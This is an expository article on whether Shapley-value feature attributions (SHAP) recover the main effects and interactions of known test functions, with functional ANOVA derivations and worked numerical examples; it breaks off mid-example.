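# Do Shapley-value feature attributions recover the main effects and interactions of a known function?

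## Shapley attributions, main effects and interactions: the terms of the question

A feature attribution is a number that an explanation method assigns to one input of a model for one prediction. Suppose a model uses a patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol (its features) to predict their risk of heart disease. The attributions split the gap between this patient's predicted risk and the average predicted risk into three shares, one per feature. Some of the most popular attribution methods use the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach its common name, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), and the Python package shap made it easy to apply to trained models.

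Users tend to read a feature's SHAP value as that feature's effect. Lundberg and Lee themselves wrote that methods of this kind "attribute an effect" to each feature, and clinical papers now use the word too. *Development of an Interpretable Triage Tool for Colorectal Polyp Risk Stratification* says that its SHAP plots "illustrate the direction and magnitude of each feature's effect". *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* describes its SHAP plots as showing the direction of each feature's effect on the predicted probability of a referral.

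*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who learns that age has a SHAP value of −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and zero for a 53-year-old patient. The doctor concludes that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher if that patient were older. This follows if the model is additive, meaning a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. It can fail for other models. The paper shows a patient whose predicted risk falls with age, although the SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients.

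For a linear model with independent features, the doctor would be right. As Lundberg and Lee note, a feature's attribution is then its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. A coefficient of 2, a value of 5 and an average of 3 give an attribution of 4, which is exactly how much the output differs from what an average value of the feature would give. The doctor could be wrong when a model multiplies features together, or branches on one feature and then on another, because the effect of one feature then depends on the others. With real data nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can check the attributions. In a synthetic test, the tester writes down a function whose main effects and interactions follow from its formula, computes the attributions and compares the two.

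### Coalitions, value functions and the Shapley formula

Shapley attributions explain the output of a function f of d features at a point x. A coalition S is a set of features treated as known, while the others are averaged out. The value function v gives the expected output v(S) for each coalition, so v(∅) is the average output and the value for all d features is f(x).

In practice, one averages over a background sample, a set of data rows that supply values for the unknown features. To estimate the expected output when only age is known to be 43, one sets age to 43 in every background row, leaves the other columns unchanged, runs the function on each altered row and averages the results. This procedure ignores anything that an age of 43 implies about other features, such as blood pressure. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call this value function interventional in *True to the Model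 or True to the Data?*. An observational value function instead draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known ones. The two agree when the features are independent. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider the value function often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

Adding feature i to a coalition S changes the expected output by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The size of that change usually depends on what S already contains. Shapley's solution is to average it over all the orders in which the features could become known:

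φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of the d! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features, the change from adding feature 1 to S has weight 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S is {2}, 1/6 when S is {3}, and 1/3 when S is {2, 3}.

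Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms, which Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, list as follows:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
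- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each attribution is the sum of the two corresponding attributions.

None of these axioms is stated in terms of main effects or interactions. Efficiency fixes the sum of the attributions but not what goes into each one. The dummy axiom gives zero to any feature that has no effect on the function, but a feature may also get zero when it has a substantial effect.

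The formula takes a lot of computation because the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Twenty features make 1,048,576 coalitions, and with 100 background rows a direct calculation needs more than 100 million runs of the function to explain one prediction. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same 2017 paper, needs only the function's outputs. It runs the function on a sample of coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced the method now called TreeSHAP, which calculates the values from the splits and leaves of a tree ensemble (a model that combines many decision trees) without sampling coalitions.

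### Main effects and interactions

The other side of the comparison comes from statistics. Functional ANOVA (ANOVA stands for analysis of variance) splits a function of independent inputs into a constant, one term for each input, one for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a term for all of them together:

f(x) = f0 + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f12…d(x)

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, credit the result to Wassily Hoeffding (1948) and Charles Stone (1994). It holds for any function whose output has finite variance.

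The components build up from the constant f0, which is the average output. The main effect of x1 is the expected output when only x1 is known, minus the constant. The interaction of x1 and x2 is the expected output when both are known, minus the constant and the two main effects. For a larger set of features, the component is the output averaged over the inputs outside the set, minus the constant and the components of all smaller sets within it. The number of features in an interaction is its order. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) describe a component as a pure effect, since it holds only what remains after this subtraction.

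With independent inputs, every component except the constant averages to zero over any one of its inputs. This property makes the split unique. Without it, one could subtract 3 from the constant and add 3 to the main effect of x1, or move some function of x1 from an interaction into the main effect, without changing the total. The main effect of x1 would then have no definite value, so one could not test whether an attribution matches it.

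The zero averages also make different components orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero, so the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the components. Main effects account for all of the variance in an additive function, but they are zero everywhere in the product of two independent inputs that each average to zero, where the interaction accounts for all of it. Most functions of interest lie between these extremes, and the interactions' share of the variance measures how much of the function a list of main effects would leave out.

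### A case with two features

In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) give a small numerical example that relates Shapley attributions to main effects and interactions. It considers one point (x1, x2) of a function of two features, treated here as independent.

| Features known | Expected output | Component |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | constant: 5 |
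| x1 | 10 | main effect of x1: 10 − 5 = 5 |
| x2 | 3 | main effect of x2: 3 − 5 = −2 |
| x1 and x2 | 12 | interaction: 12 − 5 − 5 + 2 = 4 |

If the two features did not interact, the expected output given both would be 5 + 5 − 2 = 8. It is 12, so the interaction is 4.

The Shapley values need only the middle column. There are two orders. If x1 becomes known first, it raises the expected output from 5 to 10, and x2 then raises it from 10 to 12. If x2 comes first, it lowers the expected output from 5 to 3, and x1 then raises it from 3 to 12. So x1 adds 5 in one order and 9 in the other, an average of 7. For x2 the two changes are 2 and −2, and the average is 0. The attributions add up to 7, which is 12 − 5, as efficiency requires. (Liu and colleagues print the Shapley formula without its factor of 1/d. Anyone who checks the case with the formula as printed will get 14 and 0, which break the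 efficiency axiom.)

Neither attribution equals the feature's main effect. Each adds half of the interaction, which is 2, to the main effect, raising x1 from 5 to 7 and x2 from −2 to 0. Despite its attribution of 0, x2 matters here, since it shifts the expected output whether it becomes known before x1 or after. The attributions also do not determine the main effects and interaction. A function with expected outputs of 5, 12, 5 and 12 in the same four rows also has Shapley values of 7 and 0, but it has a main effect of 7 for x1, no main effect for x2 and no interaction.

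Such cancellations also occur without hand-picked expected outputs. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, took the function x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, with both inputs standardized and a correlation of 0.3 between them. At the point (1, −0.7), the SHAP value of x1 is zero because the part that depends on x1 alone contributes 0.4 and x1's half of the joint part contributes −0.4.

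The parts in that second example are Harsanyi dividends, the game theory term for the part of a value function due to a set of features and to none of its smaller subsets. They are not strictly functional ANOVA components, because the inputs are correlated. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) point out in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* that any value function can be split into dividends, but that the dividends can be read as functional ANOVA components only if the features are independent. In the case with outputs of 5, 10, 3 and 12, the dividends equal the components.

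### Which function the attributions should recover

"Do the attributions recover the true effects?" can mean two things, which published experiments do not always distinguish. It can mean whether the attributions match the main effects and interactions of the function that the attribution method queries. It can also mean whether they match those of the generating function, which produced the training data, when the method has queried only a model fitted to those data.

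Liu and colleagues use one symbol for the trained model and another for the target function it approximates. The distinction matters when SHAP values don't match the known function. Suppose a researcher draws inputs, computes outputs from a known formula, adds noise, trains a boosted tree model and finds that the SHAP value of x1 differs noticeably from the main effect of x1 in the formula. The SHAP value may include part of an interaction. But the trees may also have learned the formula badly, in which case the SHAP value could accurately describe a poor model. If the researcher computes SHAP values directly from the formula instead of from a trained model, poor fitting can't explain the mismatch.

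Chen and colleagues illustrate the two aims with a bank and a laboratory. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model treated the application, so explaining a more accurate model of credit risk would not help. Cancer biologists who train a model to predict drug response from gene expression care little about the model itself and want to know which genes drive the response. Chen and colleagues simulated this second case, with drug response equal to the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. A Lasso tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the others. A dropped gene gets an interventional SHAP value of zero, which is correct for the model but wrong for the generating function if the gene is one of the 40.

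Like the bank, the doctor in Günther and colleagues' example wants to decide whether to trust the model's output, not to learn how age relates to heart disease. They consider it another misreading to assume that interventional SHAP values reveal real-world statistical or causal relationships.

Recovering the generating function also requires assumptions that explaining a model does not. To compute v(S), the method combines the values of the features in S from one row with the values of the remaining features from another. If the features are correlated, some of these combinations may never occur in the data. A fitted model still returns an output for them, which is part of the model's behavior, but the training data don't show what the generating function would have returned. Liu and colleagues conclude that the expected outputs of the generating function are identifiable only if the features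 are independent or a further restriction, such as a parametric form, determines how the function behaves where there are no data.

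## Choosing a test function and deriving its true parts

A synthetic test needs both a formula and a distribution for its inputs, because each main effect or interaction is an average of the function over that distribution, minus the components that involve fewer inputs. These effects often differ from the terms in the formula. The derivations below assume independent inputs.

### What different functions test

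An additive function, such as 10·x4 + 5·x5, has no interactions, so each feature's exact attribution equals its main effect. If the computed attributions differ, the computation has an error. Additive functions are therefore a good first check, but they can't show how Shapley values attribute interactions.

Products can. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (2019) describes two common benchmarks from sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each input contributes to the variation of an output. One is the Sobol' g-function, which multiplies together one factor per feature:

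(|4xᵢ − 2| + cᵢ) / (1 + cᵢ), with xᵢ uniform between 0 and 1

Each factor averages 1, so the main effect of x1 is its factor minus 1. The constants cᵢ control how much the factors vary. With two features and constants of 0 and 4, the interaction accounts for 1.3% of the variance. Lowering the 4 to 0.5 raises that share to 9.3%.

A threshold rule returns 1 if certain features all exceed their cut-offs and 0 otherwise. A small decision tree represents such a rule exactly, so a tester can write the tree by hand and run TreeSHAP on it without training a model. If two features each exceed their cut-off half the time, the two main effects and the interaction each account for a third of the variance. With three such features, the main effects together account for 3/7 of the variance, the two-way interactions together for 3/7, and the three-way interaction for 1/7.

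The function x1·x2·x3, with each input equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, is a pure three-way interaction. Averaging over any one input gives zero, so the function has no main effects or two-way interactions.

Adding features that don't affect the output tests whether a method wrongly gives them nonzero attributions. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses functions with 50 inputs, of which only the first ten affect the output. If the inputs are independent, the dummy axiom implies that the attribution of each of the other 40 is exactly zero at every point.

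A feature can also affect the output only through interactions. The other common benchmark, the Ishigami function, is sin(x1) + 7·sin²(x2) + 0.1·x3⁴·sin(x1), with all inputs uniform between −π and π. Because sin(x1) averages to zero, x3 has no main effect, but its interaction with x1 accounts for 24% of the variance. Any attribution to x3 must therefore come from the interaction or from an error.

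### Averaging and subtracting

The function x1 + 2·x1·x2 is simple enough to work through by hand. Let the inputs be independent with means m1 and m2.

1. Average over both inputs. Independence makes the average of x1·x2 equal to m1·m2, so the constant is m1 + 2·m1·m2.
2. Hold x1 fixed and average over x2, which gives x1 + 2·m2·x1. Subtracting the constant leaves the main effect of x1: (1 + 2·m2)(x1 − m1).
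3. Hold x2 fixed and average over x1, which gives m1 + 2·m1·x2. Subtracting the constant leaves the main effect of x2: 2·m1·(x2 − m2).
4. Subtract the constant and both main effects from the function. What remains is the interaction: 2(x1 − m1)(x2 − m2).

One can check that the four parts add up to the original function and that each part except the constant averages to zero over any one of its inputs.

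The main effect of x1 depends on the mean of x2, because raising x1 by 1 changes the output by 1 + 2·x2 and the main effect uses the average of that change. The table below applies the formulas to three input distributions.

| Inputs | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction | Interaction's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both +1 or −1, equally likely | x1 | 0 | 2·x1·x2 | 80% |
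| as above, but x2 is +1 only a quarter of the time | 0 | 0 | 2·x1·(x2 + 0.5) | 100% |
| both uniform between 0 and 1 | 2(x1 − 0.5) | x2 − 0.5 | 2(x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5) | 6.25% |

In the second row, the slope of x1 is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 the rest of the time, so it averages to zero. This means x1 has no main effect, even though the formula contains it as a separate term.

For more features the procedure is the same but longer. Herren and colleagues write it out for three. To get the three-way interaction, one takes the output, subtracts the three averages in which one feature is unknown, adds back the three in which two are unknown, and subtracts the constant. In general, as Ferrere and colleagues state for independent inputs, the component for a set of features S is an alternating sum:

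f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

The sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and v is the value function.

### Written terms are not components

It is easy to read the answer straight off the formula, taking x1 as the main effect and 2·x1·x2 as the interaction. This is correct only when both inputs average zero. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show why the notation can't settle the matter. One can re-center a product at any two numbers α and β without changing the function:

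x1 + 2·x1·x2 = −2αβ + (1 + 2β)·x1 + 2α·x2 + 2(x1 − α)(x2 − β)

Each choice of α and β suggests different main effects. If the inputs are independent, the last term is the interaction only when α = m1 and β = m2.

A term that contains several features may consist mostly of main effects. One function in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* includes the term 2^(x3 + x5 + x6), with inputs uniform between −1 and 1. Averaging and subtracting shows that main effects account for 86% of the term's variance, interactions of two features for 13%, and the three-way interaction for 0.7%. An experimenter who counted this term as a three-way interaction would be testing whether a method can find a very small effect. Some terms with several features contain no interaction, such as log(x1·x2), which Lengerich and colleagues point out is equal to log(x1) + log(x2).

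*Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke, 2018) derives the components of the Ishigami function under three input distributions. With the usual constants, the main effect of x1 is 2.95 sin(x1) when the inputs are uniform between −π and π, and 1.3 sin(x1) when they follow a standard normal distribution. If the inputs are uniform between 0 and π, sin(x1) no longer averages to zero, so x3 gains a main effect that it lacks in the other two cases. A tester therefore can't rely on a published list of true effects if it was derived for a different input distribution.

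### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues use the term purification for moving any part of an interaction that smaller components can express into those components. Their algorithm works on piecewise-constant functions, such as tree ensembles, whose interactions can be stored as tables of numbers. It subtracts each row's average from that row and adds it to the main effect of the row's feature, then does the same for the columns. Finally, it moves the averages of the main effects into the constant.

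The AND rule returns 1 if x1 and x2 both equal 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the four combinations are equally likely and someone has recorded the entire rule as an interaction.

| x1, x2 | Recorded interaction | After subtracting row averages | After subtracting column averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

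The row averages are 0 for x1 = 0 and 0.5 for x1 = 1. Their mean, 0.25, is the constant. Subtracting it from the row averages gives x1 a main effect of −0.25 at x1 = 0 and 0.25 at x1 = 1. The column averages give x2 the same main effect. The last column of the table shows the pure interaction.

The OR rule, which returns 1 if at least one feature equals 1, has the same main effects as AND and a constant of 0.75. Lengerich and colleagues call the interactions of AND and OR identical, but the two have opposite signs in their formulas. Both interactions are multiples of XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one feature equals 1.

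When all combinations have equal weight, one pass over the rows and columns is enough. With unequal weights, subtracting the column averages can make the row averages nonzero again, so the algorithm repeats the two steps. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the amount still to be moved shrinks quickly. About ten iterations are enough to reduce it by a factor of 1,000. For interactions of three or more features, the algorithm starts with the highest-order interactions and works down.

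Purification can change the conclusions of an experiment. In 2016, Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether random forests, which average many decision trees, can learn interactions between genetic variants. Their results seemed to show that the forests were bad at it. Lengerich and colleagues later purified the five functions that generated the data. The "interaction only" function, x1·x2, turned out to have main effects with coefficients of 0.5, and the "synergistic" function, x1 + x2 + x1·x2, had main effects with coefficients of 1.5. The four functions that contained an interaction all had the same strength of pure interaction. Lengerich and colleagues concluded that the forests found interactions more readily when their features also had strong main effects.

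### Friedman's benchmark function

Jerome Friedman proposed one of the most widely used test functions for regression methods in 1991:

f(x) = 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5

The inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Testers usually add inputs that the function doesn't use. In *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, for example, Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025) brought the total to 10 or 30 features this way.

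Three main effects need only centering. They are 20·(x3 − 0.5)² − 5/3 for x3, 10·(x4 − 0.5) for x4 and 5·(x5 − 0.5) for x5. The sine term takes more work. To find the main effect of x1, hold x1 fixed and average over x2, which means integrating from 0 to 1:

∫ 10·sin(π·x1·x2) dx2 = [ −10·cos(π·x1·x2) / (π·x1) ] = 10·(1 − cos(π·x1)) / (π·x1)

The next step is to subtract the average of this expression over x1. That average has no elementary closed form, but numerical integration gives 5.2466, as *Fast and interpretable Support Vector Classification based on the truncated ANOVA decomposition* (2024) reports in a full derivation of the function's components. The main effect of x1 is therefore

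f1(x1) = 10·(1 − cos(π·x1)) / (π·x1) − 5.2466

The main effect of x1 rises from −5.25 at x1 = 0 to a peak of 2.00 near x1 = 0.74, then falls to 1.12 at x1 = 1. By symmetry, x2 has the same main effect. The interaction is the sine term minus its average (5.2466) and both main effects.

The interaction contributes 1.8 of the output's total variance of about 23.8, or 7.5%. By comparison, x4 contributes 8.3, and the main effects of x1 and x2 contribute 4.7 each. Even within the sine term, main effects account for 84% of the variance. A method that ignored interactions could still do well on this benchmark, so good results on it are weak evidence that a method handles interactions.

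### The two-feature test function

A better test of interactions is the function from the derivation above, with inputs that average zero:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with probability 1/2

Its main effects are x1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, and its interaction is 2·x1·x2. The constant is 0.

| x1 | x2 | Output | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction |
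|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The variances of the three components are 1, 0 and 4, so the interaction accounts for 80% of the total variance. The second feature, x2, has no main effect at any point, but changing it always changes the output by 4. To recover x2's main effect correctly, an attribution method has to assign that influence elsewhere.

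The terms of this function, as written, are its components. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, explain that for independent, balanced binary inputs, every component is a multiple of a product of ±1 variables. One can therefore design a larger test by choosing a coefficient for each product. The coefficients are the true answers, and their squares are the components' variances. This rule fails when the inputs are unbalanced, as they nearly always are in real data.

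### Finding components numerically

Many functions have averages that nobody can work out on paper. If the inputs take only a few values, a computer can run the function on every combination and weight each output by the probability of its inputs, which gives exact components. The two-feature test function needs only four runs.

For continuous inputs, one can estimate each average by sampling. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard method, which is to hold the known features fixed, draw N random values for the others, run the function on each draw and average the outputs. The typical error is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the output while the known features stay fixed, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

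The errors can be large compared with the effects. In the two-feature test function, the true main effect of x1 at x1 = 1 is 1. If the same N random rows are used to estimate this effect and the constant, the effect's standard error is 3/√N, which is 0.3 with 100 rows and 0.03 with 10,000. A background sample of 100 random rows is therefore too small to provide the true values for a test.

Sampling noise also makes absent effects look real. Palar and colleagues measure a feature's main effect by the spread of its averaged curve. A spread can't be negative, so the errors don't cancel out. In the test function, the main effect of x2 has a variance of 0, but an estimate of that variance from N random rows averages 4/N.

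When only one or two inputs need averaging, evenly spaced points are much more accurate than random ones. In Friedman's function at x1 = 1, the average of the sine term over x2 is 6.3662. Estimating it from 100 random draws gives a typical error of 0.31, while using the midpoints of 100 equal intervals gives an error of 0.0003. Grids become impractical as the number of inputs grows, because ten points per input means ten billion combinations for ten inputs. But each component of a sum is the sum of the matching components of its terms, so one can decompose each term in the formula separately. Friedman's function may have ten or more inputs, but none of its terms needs an integral over more than two.

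An interaction of k features requires 2^k averages, each with its own error, so terms that combine many features take a lot of computation to estimate. Borgonovo and colleagues give the number of function runs needed to estimate every component's variance by brute force as (2ⁿ − 1) times the product of two nested sample sizes, where n is the number of inputs. With ten inputs and samples of 1,000 each, that is about a billion runs.

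## What an exact Shapley value contains when inputs are independent

A tester who has the components of a function can work out its exact attributions by simple arithmetic, before running any software. When the inputs are independent, a feature's Shapley value is its main effect, plus half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, plus a third of each three-way interaction, and so on:

φᵢ(x) = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + … + (1/d) f12…d

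The sums run over the interactions that include feature i, and every component takes its value at the point x.

### Deriving the equal split

The proof uses Harsanyi dividends, which assign each set of features T a value m(T) such that v(S) is the sum of m(T) over all subsets T of S.

Suppose feature i becomes known just after the features in S. The expected output changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The dividends of sets without i appear in both terms and cancel. What remains are the dividends of the sets that contain i and whose other members all belong to S. The whole dividend of a set therefore goes to whichever of its members becomes known last. In a random order, each of the k members of a set is equally likely to come last, so feature i receives the dividend in 1/k of the orders. Averaging over all orders gives

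φᵢ = Σ m(T) / |T|

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain i.

Herren and colleagues carry out the same calculation for three features, using the weights in the Shapley formula. For feature 1 it looks like this:

| Already known | Change when feature 1 becomes known | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | f1 | 1/3 |
| feature 2 | f1 + f12 | 1/6 |
| feature 3 | f1 + f13 | 1/6 |
| features 2 and 3 | f1 + f12 + f13 + f123 | 1/3 |

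The main effect appears in every row, so its weights add up to 1. The interaction f12 appears in the second and fourth rows, and f13 in the third and fourth, so each gets a total weight of 1/2. The three-way interaction appears only in the last row and gets 1/3.

Several groups found this result independently. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, trace the formula for a single value function to Michel Grabisch's 1997 work and list later rediscoveries by Keevers, by Herren and Hahn, and by Hiabu and colleagues. Art Owen proved a version for variances in 2014. Bordt and von Luxburg showed that the dividends, taken over all points x, split the function into parts for any value function that equals f(x) when all features are known and otherwise depends only on the values of the known features. Hiabu and colleagues derived the equal split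 for the interventional value function without using the Shapley axioms.

### When dividends are functional ANOVA components

The identity for dividends always holds. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti state it for value functions in general, with no condition on the inputs, in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (2024). The version with main effects and interactions holds only if the value function averages over a product distribution, in which the features are independent. Herren and colleagues say in their 2026 revision that earlier versions of their paper did not make this difference clear.

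In Hiabu and colleagues' example, the function is x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 and the inputs are correlated. The dividend of x1 is x1 − 0.6, which averages −0.6, whereas a functional ANOVA main effect must average zero. The dividend of the pair averages 1.2. Each feature's attribution is still its own dividend plus half of the pair's.

The independence condition applies to the distribution that the method averages over, which can differ from the distribution of the data. Herren and colleagues note that one can compute the expected outputs as if the features were independent, by drawing each unknown feature separately. The attributions then contain the components for that artificial distribution. Even when the features are independent, a background sample usually has small correlations by chance. For the two-feature test function, a background of four rows, one for each combination of inputs, avoids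 them.

### Attributions of the two-feature test function

For the test function x1 + 2·x1·x2, whose written terms are its components, the identity gives

φ1 = x1 + x1·x2 and φ2 = x1·x2

| x1 | x2 | Output | Main effect of x1 | Attribution of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
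| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No attribution in the table equals its feature's main effect. The first feature has a main effect of 1 or −1, but its attribution is twice the main effect when x2 is 1 and zero when x2 is −1. The second feature has no main effect, but its attribution is never zero.

The attributions are most misleading in the rows with x2 = −1, where changing x1 from 1 to −1 raises the output from −1 to 1. The attribution of x1 stays at 0 while that of x2 rises from −1 to 1, so the whole change in output is attributed to x2, even though only x1 changed.

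An attribution can also be zero without any cancellation, because the feature's main effect is zero at that point. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) gives the example cos(2π·x1) + sin(2π·x2), which has no interactions. The attribution of x1 is zero at x1 = 1/4 because its main effect crosses zero there. In the test function, the zeros come from a main effect and half an interaction cancelling out. Interactions can also cancel each other, as Bordt and von Luxburg point out. With independent ±1 inputs, the function x1·x2 − x2·x3 gives x2 an attribution of zero at (1, 1, 1), although x2 takes part in both interactions.

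Users commonly rank features over a whole dataset by averaging the absolute values of their attributions. In the test function this average is 1 for both features, so they tie, although their main effects differ. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute values of the main-effect and interaction parts before adding them, so that the parts can't cancel. Each feature's score is then its average absolute main effect plus half the average absolute interaction, giving 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. This breaks the tie, but x2's score still consists entirely of interaction.

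Two functions with the same main effects can have different attributions. When all four combinations of two binary inputs are equally likely, an input equal to 1 has a main effect of 0.25 under both the AND and OR rules. When both inputs are 1, the interaction is 0.25 under AND and −0.25 under OR, so each input's attribution is 0.375 under AND and 0.125 under OR.

### Averaging attributions over the other features

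A single attribution can be far from the main effect, but the average over the other features is exact. To see why, hold xᵢ fixed and average the identity over all the other features. The main effect of feature i depends only on xᵢ, so it stays as it is. Every interaction in the sum involves at least one other feature, and a functional ANOVA component averages to zero over any one of its inputs. All the interactions therefore vanish:

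average of φᵢ over the other features = fᵢ(xᵢ)

The table confirms this. When x1 is 1, its attributions are 2 and 0, which average 1. When x1 is −1, they are −2 and 0, which average −1. The attributions of x2 average zero at both of its values.

Hiabu and colleagues connect main effects to the partial dependence plot, a common chart of the average output when a feature is set to each of its values. The plotted curve equals the constant plus the main effect, so when inputs are independent, the averaged attributions follow the same curve, shifted down by the constant.

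The average has to keep the signs, because taking absolute values would stop positive and negative parts from cancelling. It also has to hold the feature's value fixed, because averaging a feature's attributions over all points gives zero for every feature. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) calls this overall average uninteresting and uses squares instead.

In practice, one averages over a finite number of points. At x1 = 1, the attribution of x1 is 2 or 0 with equal probability, so its standard deviation is 1. An average over n randomly chosen points has a typical error of 1/√n, or 0.1 with 100 points. Stronger interactions require more points for the same accuracy.

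Averaging the attribution of x1 over every feature except x1 and x2 gives f1 + ½f12. Subtracting the main effect f1 and doubling the remainder gives the interaction f12. Averaging over fewer features recovers higher-order interactions in the same way, so exact attributions at every point determine every component of the function except the constant. A user who sees the attributions for only one prediction cannot separate these components.

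### The variance of attributions

The spread of a feature's attributions over the data is a natural measure of its overall importance, and Enouen and Liu suggest using their variance. With independent inputs, this variance follows directly from the identity. The components are orthogonal, so their variances add up. Dividing a component by k divides its variance by k². If σ²_T is the variance of the component for the features in T, then

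variance of φᵢ = Σ σ²_T / |T|²

where the sum again runs over all sets that contain i.

Owen's measure, known as the Shapley effect, looks similar but uses different weights. It applies the Shapley formula to variances instead of outputs. The value of a coalition is the variance of the expected output given the features in it, in other words how much of the output's variance those features explain. With independent inputs, this is the sum of the variances of all the components that involve only features in the coalition. The variances σ²_T are then the dividends, and the equal split gives the result that Owen and Prieur state as a theorem:

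Shapley effect of feature i = Σ σ²_T / |T|

In the test function, the main effect of x1 has a variance of 1 and the interaction has a variance of 4.

| Measure | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the main effect | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Variance of the attributions | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley effect | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Variance of all components that include the feature | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Only the Shapley effects add up to the total variance of the output, which is 5. The variances of the attributions add up to 2 less because both attributions contain the same half of the interaction, which gives them a covariance of 1. The variance of their sum includes this covariance twice. The first and last rows are Sobol' indices, the standard importance measures in sensitivity analysis, before division by the total variance. Owen and Prieur note that the Shapley effect always lies between these two indices.

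The choice of measure matters more for higher-order interactions. For the product of three ±1 inputs, the variance of each attribution is 1/9 and each Shapley effect is 1/3. The choice makes little difference in Friedman's function, where interactions are weak. The variance of x1's attributions is about 5.1 and its Shapley effect is about 5.6.

One can also compute Shapley effects by averaging over individual points. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* does this by squaring the difference between each coalition's expected output and the average output before applying the Shapley formula. At (1, 1) in the test function, the squared differences are 1 when only x1 is known, 0 when only x2 is known and 9 when both are. The Shapley values are therefore 5 for x1 and 4 for x2. The point (−1, 1) gives the same values, and the two points with x2 = −1 each give 1 and 0. The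 averages over all four points are 3 and 2, which are the Shapley effects. Squaring the ordinary attributions and then averaging gives 2 and 1 instead, so the squaring must come before the Shapley formula.

### A theorem about when SHAP succeeds

Enouen and Liu consider a class of functions to which the unknown function might belong. They prove that SHAP succeeds on the class if and only if no function in it has interactions.

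The SHAP trace, as Enouen and Liu call it, records the attributions of all features at a chosen point and at every point that differs from it in only one feature. SHAP "succeeds" on a class of functions if, however one divides the class into two hypotheses, the trace always shows which is true. For example, one hypothesis might be that the output depends on x1, and the other that it doesn't. Since a hypothesis may consist of a single function, one must be able to tell from the trace exactly which function produced it.

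If the function has no interactions, each feature's attribution is its main effect. The trace covers every value of each feature, so it contains every main effect in full. The main effects and the constant together determine the function, which proves one direction of the theorem.

The other direction says that interactions prevent this. Take three independent inputs, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the function

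x1 + x2 + x3 − 2(x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3) + 3·x1·x2·x3

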